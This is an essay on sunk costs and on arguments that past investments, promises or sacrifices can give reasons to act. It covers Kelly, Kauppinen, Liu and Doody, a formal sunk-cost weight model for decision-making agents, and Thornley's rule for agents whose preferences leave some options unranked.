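# Sunk Costs, Acting for the Sake of the Past, and Commitment Devices in Agents

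## What a sunk cost is and what it means to honor one

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. The price of a non-refundable concert ticket is a sunk cost, and so are the years a student has put into a thesis. An expense can also be partly sunk. If the holder of a $100 ticket can resell it for $30, only $70 is sunk. The other $30 is a present cost of going to the concert, since going means giving up the sale.

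Economists teach the forward-looking rule for such costs: only present and future consequences should decide a choice. The English economist William Stanley Jevons gave it a classic wording in 1871, while arguing against the idea that labor makes a product valuable. He thought the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of his day, would be worth no more than its materials if nobody had a use for it, however much work had gone into building it. "In commerce bygones are for ever bygones," he wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* (Online Library of Liberty, 2011). The rule is now official guidance in Britain. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual for appraising public spending, HM Treasury forbids officials to include sunk costs in an appraisal. It also tells them to remember that things the government has already paid for have other uses. A ministry deciding whether to stay in an office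 block it bought ten years ago should therefore ignore the purchase price but include the price the building would fetch today.

The usual argument for the rule of ignoring sunk costs compares two pairs of people. Bass presents it in *Sunk Costs*, before criticizing it, using an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Two companions are halfway to a resort where they have paid a non-refundable $100 deposit. Both feel slightly unwell and expect a better weekend at home. Another pair on the same road has the same tastes, expectations and money in the bank, but they never paid a deposit and simply had $100 less to begin with. The second pair should obviously turn back. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a decision depends on what people have now, what may follow from each option, how likely each result is and how much they would like it. The two pairs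 match in all these respects, so they should make the same choice, regardless of the deposit. The second pair has to start with $100 less because the rule lets people consider how much money they have now, and a past expense can leave them too poor for something they would otherwise do.

This argument has a gap. As Kauppinen points out in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, expected utility theory places no limit on what people may care about, provided their preferences are coherent. Someone could coherently prefer going to a dull concert and using their ticket to going to a better concert and wasting it. The forward-looking rule therefore needs another premise, that having paid for something is not in itself worth caring about. That premise is hard to dispute for a firm that wants profit. Even Doody, who defends giving weight to past costs in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy”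 Is Not a Fallacy*, grants that the textbooks are right about anyone whose main aim is to make money, so the dispute is about people with other main aims.

### A test for honoring

You honor a sunk cost when you choose to continue something that, all else equal, you would have stopped had you not incurred the cost. Doody takes this phrase from the philosopher Robert Nozick because he wants a more neutral term than "committing the sunk cost fallacy". In Doody's example, you bought a ticket to *La Traviata* two weeks ago for $100, but when Saturday comes you would rather stay in. If you had found the same ticket lying about, you would stay home. If you go because you paid for the ticket, you are honoring the $100.

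Doody explains that "all else equal" in this test means keeping tonight's options exactly as they are and removing only the history of payment. Suppose you are still keen on the opera, and a seat at the door costs $1,000, far more than you would pay. Without your $100 ticket you would have stayed home, but going does not mean you are honoring a sunk cost, because the ticket gets you in for nothing and without it you would have had to pay $1,000. The found ticket is a clean case because the finder and the buyer have the same ticket and the same options, and differ only in whether they paid.

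In most writing on the subject, honoring a sunk cost means carrying on because of past spending. Doody's definition is slightly wider, since it also covers quitting for that reason. He cites experiments by Chip Heath in which people abandoned a project once its total cost had passed its value, even when they would have lost less by finishing.

Many choices only look like honoring a sunk cost. The simplest cases are those in which past spending has changed future costs or benefits. Half a bridge is often worth finishing because finishing it costs less than building a whole one. Kauppinen mentions a person with a large mortgage who is thinking of taking a less well-paid job. The loan is in the past, but the borrower ought to worry about what the bank will do if the payments stop. Doody gives the example of opera tickets that explode if nobody uses them. Everyone with a ticket would go to prevent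 the explosion, regardless of what they had paid.

Past effort can also be evidence about the future. As Kauppinen notes, someone whose last several diets failed has good reason to doubt the next one. Such evidence can favor persisting too. Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, accept that when nobody knows how long a project will take, the time already invested may be a clue to when it will end. They contrast this with a gambler who has put $100 into a slot machine and feels sure that the jackpot must be close, even though his losses are no evidence of that.

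It is harder to say whether acting to avoid guilt counts as honoring a sunk cost. If you go to the opera only because you would feel wretched about wasting the ticket, Kauppinen, following Thomas Kelly, counts this as an ordinary forward-looking choice to avoid feeling bad later. Doody is less certain, because the answer depends on what "all else equal" holds fixed when we compare you with someone who found the ticket and would normally feel no guilt about not using it. If we imagine the finder feeling the same guilt, the finder goes too, so your payment made no difference. If we instead let the guilt disappear along with the payment, the finder stays home, and you count as honoring a sunk cost. Holding the guilt fixed seems better. Otherwise, if the opera house fined only buyers who failed to turn up, buyers who went just to avoid the fine would also count as honoring a sunk cost.

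In similar cases, Kauppinen imagines a pill that erases the relevant memories. Someone who only dreads the guilt could take the pill and stay home, but someone who thinks the payment itself is a reason to go would still have that reason. Without such a test, anyone who sees only the choice will have trouble telling the two motives apart. Doody suspects that, on a strict enough definition, hardly anyone ever honors a sunk cost.

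Two related terms are easy to confuse with honoring a sunk cost. The sunk-cost effect is the measured increase in the tendency to continue that is due to past investment itself. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action, whatever the cause. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) treats two terms as other names for sunk-cost bias: "escalation of commitment", which comes from research on organizations, and the "Concorde fallacy", which biologists named after the supersonic airliner. It is safer to keep escalation separate from sunk-cost bias. A manager who puts more money into a failing factory because her bonus depends on its staying open is escalating, but she may give no weight to what the firm has already spent.

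### One project in numbers

Suppose a firm has spent 60 on a project. Finishing it will cost another 50, and the finished product will bring in 40. The firm can't recover the 60, and the project is worth nothing if abandoned.

If the firm stops now, it ends up 60 down. If it finishes, it pays 50, receives 40 and ends up 70 down. The 60 appears in both totals and cancels out, so the comparison that matters is between 0 for stopping and a loss of 10 for finishing. An agent that follows the forward-looking rule stops. (An agent, in this literature, is whatever does the choosing: a person, a firm or a computer program.)

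In their 2017 paper Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a simple way to describe an agent that would carry on. It behaves as though stopping carried a penalty, equal to some share of everything it has spent so far. They write the share as λ, the Greek letter lambda, and it serves as the agent's sunk-cost weight. If *S* is the amount already spent, *C* the remaining cost and *B* the payoff from finishing, the agent continues when

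*B* − *C* > −λ*S*.

With λ = 0, this is the forward-looking rule. With λ = 0.25, the penalty for stopping is a quarter of 60, or 15. Finishing loses only 10, so the agent finishes.

| | Stop now | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Future costs and receipts | 0 | −10 |
| The same options as weighed with λ = 0.25 | −15 | −10 |
| Final account, including the 60 | −60 | −70 |

The 15 never appears in the firm's accounts because nobody charges or receives it, yet the agent that acts to avoid it ends up 10 poorer than it needed to be. Like the two-choosers argument, this example leaves open whether the 15 represents a mistake or something the agent reasonably cares about.

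For this project, the agent switches from stopping to continuing at λ = 1/6, where the penalty is exactly 10. The outcome also depends on how much the agent has already spent. If the firm had spent only 30, an agent with λ = 0.25 would face a penalty of 7.5 and would stop. If the firm had received the half-finished project as a gift, the penalty would be zero and the agent would stop, as with the found ticket.

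Because the penalty grows with spending, the more the agent spends, the less willing it is to stop. Suppose it spends another 25, and then learns that the remaining work will cost 60 instead of 25. Finishing now means a further loss of 20. When the penalty was 15, a loss of 20 would have made the agent stop. But it has now spent 85, the penalty has risen to 21.25, and it keeps going. The formal study of such agents, including those that foresee this tendency in themselves, starts from this rule.

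An agent like this violates what decision theorists call separability, the principle that an agent should choose at any point as it would if the decision began there. If we draw the project as a tree of choices and cut away everything before the present, the remaining choice is between 0 and a loss of 10. Any agent that starts there with nothing spent will take the 0. The agent with λ = 0.25 also takes the 0 in the cut-down tree, but it takes the loss of 10 in the full one. Doody, who takes the principle from Edward McClennen's work on choice over time, observes that honoring sunk costs appears to violate it.

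Separability is a stronger assumption than it may look. Johan Gustafsson relies on a version of it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book about how people with badly ordered preferences can end up paying for what they could have kept for free. In his version, the parts of the decision tree that an agent can no longer reach have no bearing on which options are rational now. This still allows an agent to remember its failed diets and use them to predict the next one, but it rules out treating an earlier payment or plan as a reason in its own right. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, therefore goes a little too far when it objects that this describes an agent with no memory.

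### The use of being bound

A commitment device is a step a person takes now to make a later choice more likely to match what they want now. For example, someone might give their car keys to a friend before they start drinking.

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. Credibility is valuable because it leads them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, such as lend money.

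A prepaid ticket can serve both purposes, as the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics center, illustrates with a concert. If you know that you tend to honor sunk costs, you can buy the ticket on Friday to make yourself more likely to go on Saturday, when you may feel lazy. You can also show the ticket to a friend who doubts that you will come. If the friend knows about your tendency, the ticket is good evidence that you will. Someone with λ = 0 may secure a seat by buying early, but the price they paid won't affect their decision on Saturday, and a friend who knows this learns much less from seeing the ticket.

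Promises raise the same issue without money. Bass applies the two-choosers argument to a man who promised to take in his neighbor's mail but has fallen ill, so that the trouble of fetching it now exactly balances the neighbor's likely annoyance. A second man has the same preferences, means and expectations but promised nothing. If only the future can count, the promise adds nothing, and both men should be indifferent to fetching the mail. Damage to the first man's reputation could give him a reason to fetch it, since that is a future consequence, but the promise itself could not. Bass takes this to suggest that the standard theory is incomplete. One could also conclude that other people should trust a purely forward-looking agent only when its future interests give it reason to do what they are counting on.

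The disposition that wastes 10 on the project may also lead customers to trust the agent on other contracts. Suppose that one contract in ten goes wrong in the way the project did, and that the agent with λ = 0.25 finishes those jobs at a loss of 10 each, or an average of 1 per contract. If customers know that it finishes what it starts, and will pay 2 more per contract for that assurance, it earns more than a rival that always cuts its losses. But if the rival can win the same trust by signing a penalty clause that costs it less than 1 per contract, the rival earns more.

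## Philosophical arguments that the past can give reasons

A reputation for finishing what one starts is a future benefit, so the forward-looking rule already allows for it. Some philosophers make the bolder claim that what people have spent, suffered or promised can give them a reason to act even when nothing in the future depends on it. If so, the firm's penalty of 15 for stopping might reflect something it is reasonable to care about. It is hard to say what that could be without also excusing every waste of money.

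### Promises and the redescription objection

Bass used the case of the neighbor's mail to argue that if only the future can give reasons, having made a promise adds no reason to act. Nearly everyone thinks that having promised is in itself a reason, so either most people are wrong about promises or the doctrine that only the future can give reasons is false.

Bass uses a deathbed promise to rule out the reply about reputation that was available in the mail case. You make a promise to a dying friend, nobody else knows about it, and the friend dies soon afterwards. On Bass's reading of expected utility theory, you should break the promise if doing so would now bring you even a small gain. Yet people tend to take deathbed promises especially seriously.

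A defender of the theory can say that you would lose something by breaking the promise after all, because you would stop being a person who keeps promises. Bass distrusts this answer because it recasts a fact about the past as a present asset. The same answer would also justify the couple in driving on to the resort, since they could say that they value being people who honor sunk costs and would lose that by turning back. Bass sees four possible responses: find a difference between promises and deposits that matters under the theory, count both as assets, count neither, or conclude that the theory is incomplete. He doubts that the first will succeed and chooses the last, though he agrees that the couple should turn back.

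The two cases differ because a promise gives another person a claim on you, while the resort has no claim on its guests' company. But expected utility theory puts no limit on what people may care about, so it allows them to give weight to deposits as well as claims. To treat the two cases differently, we have to say which concerns are reasonable.

The orthodox side can press this point further. Suppose we let the firm count "the 60 was not wasted" as part of the outcome. Then it makes no mistake by finishing at a loss of 10, provided that avoiding waste is worth more than 10 to it. But a firm that finishes at a loss of 10,000 makes no mistake either, if we suppose that it cares enough about avoiding waste. Doody admits that we can invent a desire to make sense of any bizarre behavior, such as poking yourself in the eye.

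Redescribing options can even hide plain inconsistency. A diner who picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup is choosing in a circle, but the circle disappears if we count "soup when salad was on offer" and "soup when pasta was on offer" as different meals. Kauppinen takes this point from the philosopher John Broome, who concluded that a preference between two options is rational only if they differ in some good or bad respect.

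If every possible choice passes the test, the test is useless as advice, so we need some limit on which preferences are reasonable. The textbook limit is that differences wholly in the past don't count. Anyone who rejects it has to offer another, which should at least rule out the homeowner who burns down his house so that his fire insurance won't have gone to waste. Doody uses fire insurance as an example of a sunk cost that nobody feels any pull to honor. But the objection shows only that we need a limit, not that the textbook one is right, and the deathbed promise is some evidence that it isn't.

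### Redeeming the sacrifices of others

Later defenders of the past mostly build on the philosopher Thomas Kelly's paper *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). Suppose that other people have made large sacrifices for something valuable and can no longer finish it themselves. If you finish it, their efforts will have helped to bring about something good. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

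1. What someone does now can determine whether other people's past sacrifices were in vain.
2. It can be rational to prefer that they were not.
3. To act on that preference, one must know who sacrificed what, and for what end, even if one already knows everything that will happen after each possible act.
4. So past costs can matter to a rational choice for more than what they reveal about the future.

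The third premise is aimed at economists who accept past costs only as evidence about the future. *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020), a summary of the paper, explains that Kelly therefore imagines an agent who foresees everything and doesn't need such evidence. She can choose an act with slightly better results or one that redeems someone's efforts. She still needs to know the history to tell which act would redeem those efforts, and that history may affect her choice.

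An economist could reply that "their sacrifice was not in vain" is one of the act's results, so the forward-looking rule already counts it. This reply keeps the rule's wording but not its substance, because two people with different pasts who face exactly the same future events could then have different reasons. The two-choosers argument was supposed to rule that out.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kelly suggests that a preference for redemption can come from respect for other people and their projects. He also argues that either no preference is irrational in itself or, if some are, it is unclear why this one should be among them. The claim that no preference is irrational in itself is open to the redescription objection, since it would also defend the homeowner with the matches. The second alternative is more promising, but it leaves open which past efforts deserve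 redeeming.

Brian Weatherson, writing on the blog Crooked Timber in 2004, asked for a theory of when past costs are worth redeeming. His example was the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Redeeming a bad signing was not a good enough reason to play him every day. Weatherson noticed that Kelly often speaks of redeeming "sacrifices" and wondered what sets these apart from other costs. If the reason to redeem a sacrifice is respect for people who gave something up for a cause, that may explain why a bad contract gives a club no such reason.

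Critics might also say that redemption isn't what they meant by honoring sunk costs. Kelly replies with a dilemma about the definition. On a wide definition, people honor sunk costs whenever past investment makes them more likely to continue. Such behavior is common, but it includes redeeming other people's efforts, which need not be irrational. A narrow definition excludes anyone who has an independent preference for finishing what somebody began. Honoring sunk costs in that sense may well be irrational, but the standard examples no longer count as cases of it. One such example is the argument that the United States had to stay in Vietnam because of the soldiers who had already died there. People who argued this way wanted those deaths not to have been in vain, which is an independent preference.

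The same argument recurred during the war in Iraq. Barry Schwartz's *The 'sunk-cost fallacy'* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2006) reports that President Bush cited the more than 2,600 Americans already killed as one reason for staying. Schwartz replied that if past commitment is the reason for staying the course, we need a better one. *Good generals let their soldiers die in vain* (2012), from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, goes further and argues that generals who fight on so that their men won't have died for nothing are almost always on the losing side and lose far more men than anyone could justify.

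Kelly can agree that these generals are wrong to sacrifice many future lives to redeem past ones. On his view, their error is in how they value lives, and is not a sunk cost fallacy. His definition of redemption also excludes the worst cases, because it requires past efforts to contribute to something valuable. Continuing to fight a battle that nobody can win therefore does not redeem the lives already lost.

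The danger arises when victory is unlikely but possible. Suppose that winning is worth 100 lives to a general, and that each new offensive will kill 20 of his soldiers and has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Looking only forward, he expects a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, so he should withdraw. Now suppose he also counts redemption, at half a life for each soldier who has already died. With 100 dead, victory is worth 150 and the expected gain is 15, so he still withdraws. With 300 dead, victory is worth 250 and the expected gain is 25, so he attacks. If the attack fails, there are 320 dead and the case for another is stronger, so the campaign gets harder to stop as the losses grow, as with the firm's growing penalty.

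Unlike that penalty, redemption depends on success. If the odds fell to one in twenty, the general with 320 dead would expect a gain of only 13 and would withdraw. He would also never attack at one chance in ten if redemption could add at most 50 lives to the value of victory. Kelly's argument doesn't include such a ceiling, and without one, a general who followed it could prolong a disaster for a long time.

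Past losses can also count in favor of stopping. Seth Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* sets redemption aside and asks whether the harm already done in pursuing a goal can make it wrong to continue. In his example, a trolley is heading for five people. Pulling a lever may stop it safely, or may send it round a loop, where it kills one person and comes back towards the five. Another person then takes the victim's place on the loop, and you face the same choice. Suppose that saving the five justifies at most one expected death. If past deaths are irrelevant, and it was right to pull the lever once, it is right to pull it every time, however many people have already died. If instead the limit covers all deaths, past and expected, the first death uses it up, and you may not pull the lever again even when the risk of another death is one in a thousand.

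Lazar finds both answers unacceptable. He proposes that each loss weakens the reason to pursue the goal, though never below a certain minimum. On this view, you may still run a small risk after many deaths, but at some point you may no longer repeat the original gamble. Past losses can also favor either stopping or carrying on. A general might have to weigh the civilians he has killed, who count against another attack, against his own dead soldiers, who count for it.

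### Making one's own past count

People may also be able to redeem their own failures. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman argued that the value of a stretch of life depends on how its events fit together as a story, as well as on how well each moment goes. *Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010), by Connie Rosati, explains that on this view a later event can change what we may truthfully say about an earlier one and which feelings about it are appropriate. For example, a mistake that taught someone an important lesson can be less of a loss than one that led nowhere.

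Elizabeth Anderson gave another example in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). A couple who have spent years building up a family restaurant could reasonably turn down a lucrative offer for it because of what selling would mean for their life's work. They might also refuse simply because they enjoy running a restaurant. To separate the two motives, we can imagine new owners who enjoy it just as much but have no history there. If the new owners should sell and the couple should not, the couple's past explains the difference.

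Kauppinen tries to say when it should. He proposes that a past investment is truly sunk if and only if nothing you do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. It is irrational to care about costs that are sunk in this sense, but he thinks that many past efforts are not:

1. What you do is good for you partly through its "teleological significance", meaning its contribution to your excellence as someone who pursues aims over time.
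2. Later actions can change that contribution.
3. You have reason to care about your own good at any time when you can affect it.
4. So self-interest can favor an option because of what it does for your past, even if another option offers an equally good future.

Some truths about the past depend on later events, so the second premise doesn't require present acts to cause past events. In an example Kauppinen borrows from the philosopher Arthur Danto, even a perfectly informed chronicler in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. Similarly, whether a year of study contributed to a discovery may depend on what the student does next.

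Kauppinen's main case is Jerry, a lawyer and former addict who has offers from two charities. One helps immigrants, and the other helps inner-city youths, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. The causes are equally worthy, and Jerry would be equally successful and happy in either job. But if he works with the youths, he can draw on his years of addiction to understand and advise them, so those years will have contributed something. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a reason to prefer that job, even if he could take a pill to forget his past. A colleague with the same prospects but no history of addiction would have no reason to prefer either job.

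The second case concerns merit. Sally, an architecture student, would be equally happy to win her school's Classical prize or its Modernist one, but can accept only one. She flips a coin to choose which to work towards, and writes an excellent study of rococo buildings. The Classical judges offer her their prize. The Modernist judges know that her work has nothing to do with modernism, but they offer her theirs too, because they admire her effort and have never given the prize to anyone from her minority group. Her work wins her a prize either way, but only the Classical prize would reward what she achieved. On Kauppinen's account, effort and skill make success matter more, so her past work makes that prize worth more to her.

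This limit rules out going to a concert just to use the ticket. Buying a ticket barely counts as pursuing an aim, and using it adds almost nothing to the value of having bought it. The limit also excludes worthless aims. Kauppinen imagines someone who grew up in a cult, spent his teenage years filling a lake with trash, and now designs recyclable solar cells. He has no good reason to go back and finish filling the lake. If he had instead given up the solar cells to join the cult, it would be better for him to return to them, even though his aim would now be to fill the lake.

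Much depends on what counts as "noteworthy". A concert ticket does not. Nine years of campaigning do, in Kauppinen's example of a biologist who is offered a job by the company she campaigned against. Taking the job would mean letting the company undo her success. Half-finished degrees and struggling businesses lie somewhere in between, and people agonize over these cases. Kauppinen also uses the term "sunk cost" differently. By the usual test, a student who finishes a thesis only because of the years already spent on it is honoring a sunk cost, but Kauppinen could approve of her choice and say that the years were never sunk.

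Bass reaches a similar limit by thinking about art. The parts of a symphony are worth more together than apart, and he suggests the same is true of the work of writing them. If a composer carries on, what she wrote six weeks ago was the opening of a symphony rather than of an unfinished piece. Bass would let this decide whether she should continue only when the other considerations are close to balanced. He finds the same pattern in friendships and careers, but a deposit on a weekend away is not part of any such whole.

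Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, allows redemption to do more than break ties. Ben, a former alcoholic like Jerry, can join a prestigious law firm, which is worth 50 to him, or help young offenders with addictions, which is worth 30. His drinking years count as −50. If he joins the firm, they keep their full weight and the total is 0. If the other job redeems them completely, they drop out of the sum and the total is 30. More generally, if the job redeems a share *r* of the bad years, Ben should take it when

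30 − 50 > −50*r*,

which means when *r* is above 0.4. This has the same form as the rule for an agent with a sunk-cost weight, with *r* in place of λ. But *r* is not a fixed trait of the agent, because it depends on what the past contributes to each option.

For a later good to redeem a bad period, Liu requires that something from that period, such as a lesson or a skill, help bring about the good or be part of what makes it good. A coincidence is not enough. In Liu's example, a struggling songwriter meets her partner at the coffee shop where she works to pay the rent. She would never have met him without her sacrifices for music, but music plays no part in their relationship, so the relationship doesn't redeem those sacrifices. Liu also warns that people may focus on what they can recover and forget what they would give up to recover it or what else they could do. A student who has taken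 courses towards an engineering degree but prefers biology should stay in engineering only if that would recover more than the student would give up.

The philosopher Ian Dunkle objects that talk of redemption plays down hardship and may even excuse oppression. Liu replies that the bad years were as bad as they seemed at the time, and that redemption reduces only their weight in the person's life as a whole. This seems right for Ben, whose troubles came from his own choices. But Liu leaves aside misfortunes the person was not responsible for, where Dunkle's objection is strongest.

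This leaves the question of why anyone should care about their past good when they could attend to the present and future. Dale Dorsey, whose argument Kauppinen discusses, answers by comparing a person at different times to partners in a project. If you start knitting a sweater today, you expect your future self to recognize the effort and carry on. Your present self stands in the same relation to your past self, so expecting cooperation later while ignoring the projects you began earlier is like expecting others to return your favors while refusing to return theirs.

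Kauppinen puts a dilemma to Dorsey. If your past, present and future selves are separate beings, you may treat someone else badly by ignoring your past self's projects, but you don't fail to look after yourself. If a single self exists at all these times, there is no puzzle, because your past good is your own good.

The second half of this dilemma needs more support. Derek Parfit observed that people would rather have had a painful visit to the dentist yesterday than face one tomorrow, although both pains are equally theirs. So even if a past good was mine, that doesn't settle how much it should matter to me now. Kauppinen has a better argument in Parfit's observation that having done something shameful is as mortifying as knowing that one is going to do it. If success in one's projects is more like shame than like pain, past success should matter as much as future success.

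### Keeping up appearances

Redemption doesn't obviously explain the pull of an ordinary opera ticket. Doody explains it by what he calls diachronic misfortune. You suffer this when a series of your decisions leads to an outcome that you think worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. It may be nothing but bad luck. If you buy a ticket and stay home, anyone can see that you would have been better off staying home with the $100. If you go, people may suppose that you wanted to go all along. His argument has four steps:

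1. People feel the pull to continue when stopping would make such a misfortune plain and continuing would leave room for a believable story without it.
2. People depend on others to choose them as partners, and a visible misfortune suggests that they are fickle or judge badly.
3. Creatures in that position can be expected to develop a desire, for its own sake, to tell a flattering and believable story about their choices.
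4. It is not unreasonable to act on a desire like that, if nothing more important outweighs it.

Doody supports the first step with cases in which people have lost money but feel no pressure to honor the sunk cost. In one, you ask an opera house to change a $1,000 bill, and the clerk mistakenly gives you nine $100 bills and a ticket that looks like a tenth. You have lost as much money as an ordinary buyer and hold the same non-refundable ticket, but you feel no pressure to go. You never chose to buy the ticket, so staying home would not show that you had changed your mind or misjudged what you would enjoy.

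Fire insurance is different because people choose to buy it and, if there is no fire, would have been richer without it. But burning the house down would not hide this, because nobody would believe that the owner had wanted a fire all along. Doody makes the same point about a camper who rents an expensive raincoat and gets perfect weather, since wearing it in the sun would only draw attention to the mistake.

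Doody thinks that someone who buys a ticket just to have the option of going may still feel a pull to go when, on the night, she doesn't feel like it. If so, the simpler explanation that people stick to their plans doesn't account for the pull, because she planned to go only if she felt like it. He also doubts that Kelly's idea of redemption covers her case.

The later steps are weaker. Doody compares the wish to hide misfortune to a sweet tooth. People have a sweet tooth because sugar once helped their ancestors, and it makes enjoying even a calorie-free sweetener reasonable. But a similar story could explain a taste for revenge, and explaining a desire doesn't show that it is worth acting on. Doody acknowledges that he is justifying the desire by the good it does, and that Parfit would reject that kind of justification. Robert Nozick's defense of honoring sunk costs has the same difficulty,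 since it rests on how useful tickets can be for resisting temptation.

The second step also mixes the benefits of being predictable with those of hiding a lost bet. Doody says that people who can't tell when others are watching will cooperate better if they keep up appearances all the time. This is a good argument for being consistent but a weaker one for hiding failure, because predictability helps everyone who works with a person, while hiding a lost bet mostly helps the person who hides it and leaves their partners with less information about whom to trust.

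One might also accuse Doody of changing the subject. If you go to the opera to protect your image, then your reason is your image and not the $100, just as the owner of an exploding ticket goes to avoid the explosion. He replies that the cost and the reason are much more closely connected in his case. We can easily imagine a ticket that doesn't explode. But when people feel drawn to honor a sunk cost, the spending itself makes staying home a sign of misfortune, so we can't imagine one without the other. He offers anyone still unconvinced a version of Kelly's dilemma, and adds that "fallacy" is the wrong word on either definition, since a fallacy has to be both irrational and tempting.

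The reply is fair but incomplete, because you can have a sunk cost without having anything to hide. Suppose all your friends know you would rather stay home. The $100 is still gone, but going to the opera no longer hides anything. Doody accepts that the pull to go should then disappear. This makes his account testable, and it means someone who still felt the pull would have a motive his argument doesn't defend.

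### What each limit permits

The authors agree that the past can matter, but they would give different advice.

| | What lets the past count | Permits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking rule | Nothing, except through present and future consequences | Finishing half a bridge because the rest is cheap | Keeping a costly deathbed promise that nobody else knows about |
| Kelly | A preference that sacrifices not be in vain | Completing a project that others died for | Fighting on when victory is impossible |
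| Kauppinen | A noteworthy change in the value of your past, through worthwhile aims | Jerry's choice of the inner-city charity | Going to a concert just to use the ticket |
| Liu | A lesson, skill or other asset that helps bring about something good | Taking a somewhat worse job that redeems bad years | Paying more to recover a cost than it is worth |
| Doody | A believable story in which things went as you wished | Going to an opera you no longer want to see | Wearing the raincoat in the sun |
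| Bass | Membership in a valuable whole that takes time to make | Finishing a symphony when other reasons are nearly balanced | Driving on to the resort |

Kauppinen and Doody disagree most sharply, since Doody defends the opera-goer whom Kauppinen would call irrational. Kauppinen can defend Jerry's counseling of young addicts, but Doody's argument doesn't support it, because the counseling doesn't hide Jerry's own bad years and may well draw attention to them. Kauppinen's limit seems the better guide to what a person should do, since it depends on whether acting on the past would achieve anything worthwhile. Doody's is more useful for predicting when people will feel drawn to act on the past. All of these philosophers can condemn the arsonist, except Kelly if he relies on the claim that no preference is irrational in itself.

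Most of the persuasive examples are also ties or near-ties. Jerry's jobs are equally good, Sally likes both prizes equally, and Kelly's all-knowing agent gives up only a slightly better result. Any positive weight on the past breaks an exact tie. (When an agent can't rank the options at all, the past may have a different role.) The firm in the numerical example would give up 10 only if it put a weight of more than one sixth on the past, and it applied that weight to every project. Someone who accepts Kauppinen's or Bass's argument could reject that policy and still use the past to choose between Jerry's two jobs.

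## Consistency over time and preferences that leave options unranked

Another argument for considering the past applies to people with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. It rests only on the premise that such people shouldn't end up with something worse than they could have had. The argument doesn't depend on their caring about past sacrifices, wasted years or how their choices look to others.

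Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives a test for telling unranked options from equal ones. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, but if you add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one. The same person may be unable to say whether they prefer a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. If a small improvement to one option doesn't make them prefer it, the two were unranked.

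### How two harmless swaps can do harm

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. An agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers to trade it B for A, and it may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. Someone then offers it A-minus for B, and it may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both. Neither trade went against its preferences, and it could end up the same way even if it knew about both offers from the start.

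Gustafsson uses this example in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Thornley replies that nothing forced the agent to accept both offers. He suggests that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, a rule that would have kept this agent from ending up with A-minus. Once it has given up A, it must refuse A-minus, and it can do so without going against its preferences because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

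Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C, and the rule then forbids B because B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. Then C is worse than B, which is worse than A, so both options are worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would have kept A.

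To follow the rule, the agent has to remember what it turned down. An agent that once had A must keep B when offered A-minus, while an agent that began with B may take either. They face identical options, but the rule permits them different choices, which violates separability. Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on separability, so it already assumes that looking back is irrational, and the two swaps can't show that it is.

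They don't show that an agent has to look back either. A defender of separability can correctly say that once A is gone, the agent loses nothing by moving from B to A-minus, because it doesn't prefer B. But the agent also loses nothing by keeping B, and if it always follows Thornley's rule, it never makes the bad pair of swaps. The rule is at least a reasonable way to settle choices that preferences leave open.

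A simpler policy, which needs no memory, is to keep what one has unless offered a clear improvement. Mandler (2025) observes in *The Rationality of Choice* that agents can protect themselves this way. Such an agent would never have swapped A for B. But it misses out in the mirror-image case, raised in the discussion of the forum post *Why not subagents*, where an agent that swaps A for B can then swap B for A-plus, which is better than A. An agent following the policy refuses the first swap and never gets A-plus, while one that looks ahead accepts B to reach it.

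### Choosing without a preference

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, use policies like these to explain several habits that psychologists usually class as errors, including the sunk-cost effect. They divide the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how people rank their options and allows gaps in the ranking, and implementation theory, which covers how to choose when the ranking doesn't settle the matter. For such choices they defend two kinds of policy. Under a conservative policy, a person declines changes they don't clearly prefer. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, a person can make the first choice either way but treats it as a precedent for later ones.

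An opera ticket shows how this can produce a sunk-cost effect. Suppose you can't rank a night at the opera against a night at home, and a difference of $100 wouldn't decide it. By buying a $100 ticket, you turn down a night at home with the money still in your pocket. On Saturday, staying home would mean a night at home without the money, which is clearly worse than what you turned down. Under Thornley's rule, you should therefore go. Precedent also favors going, because you chose the opera over a night at home with the $100, and that is better than a night at home without it.

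Someone who found the same ticket, and has as much money as you have left, never turned down anything better, so they may go or stay home. If all the buyers go and half the finders do, paying has raised attendance by 50 percentage points, even though nobody cares about the $100 the buyers can't get back. This case also differs from that of Doody's opera-goer, who would rather be at home and goes to hide the fact that things turned out badly. A buyer with no preference between the two evenings keeps things from turning out badly by going.

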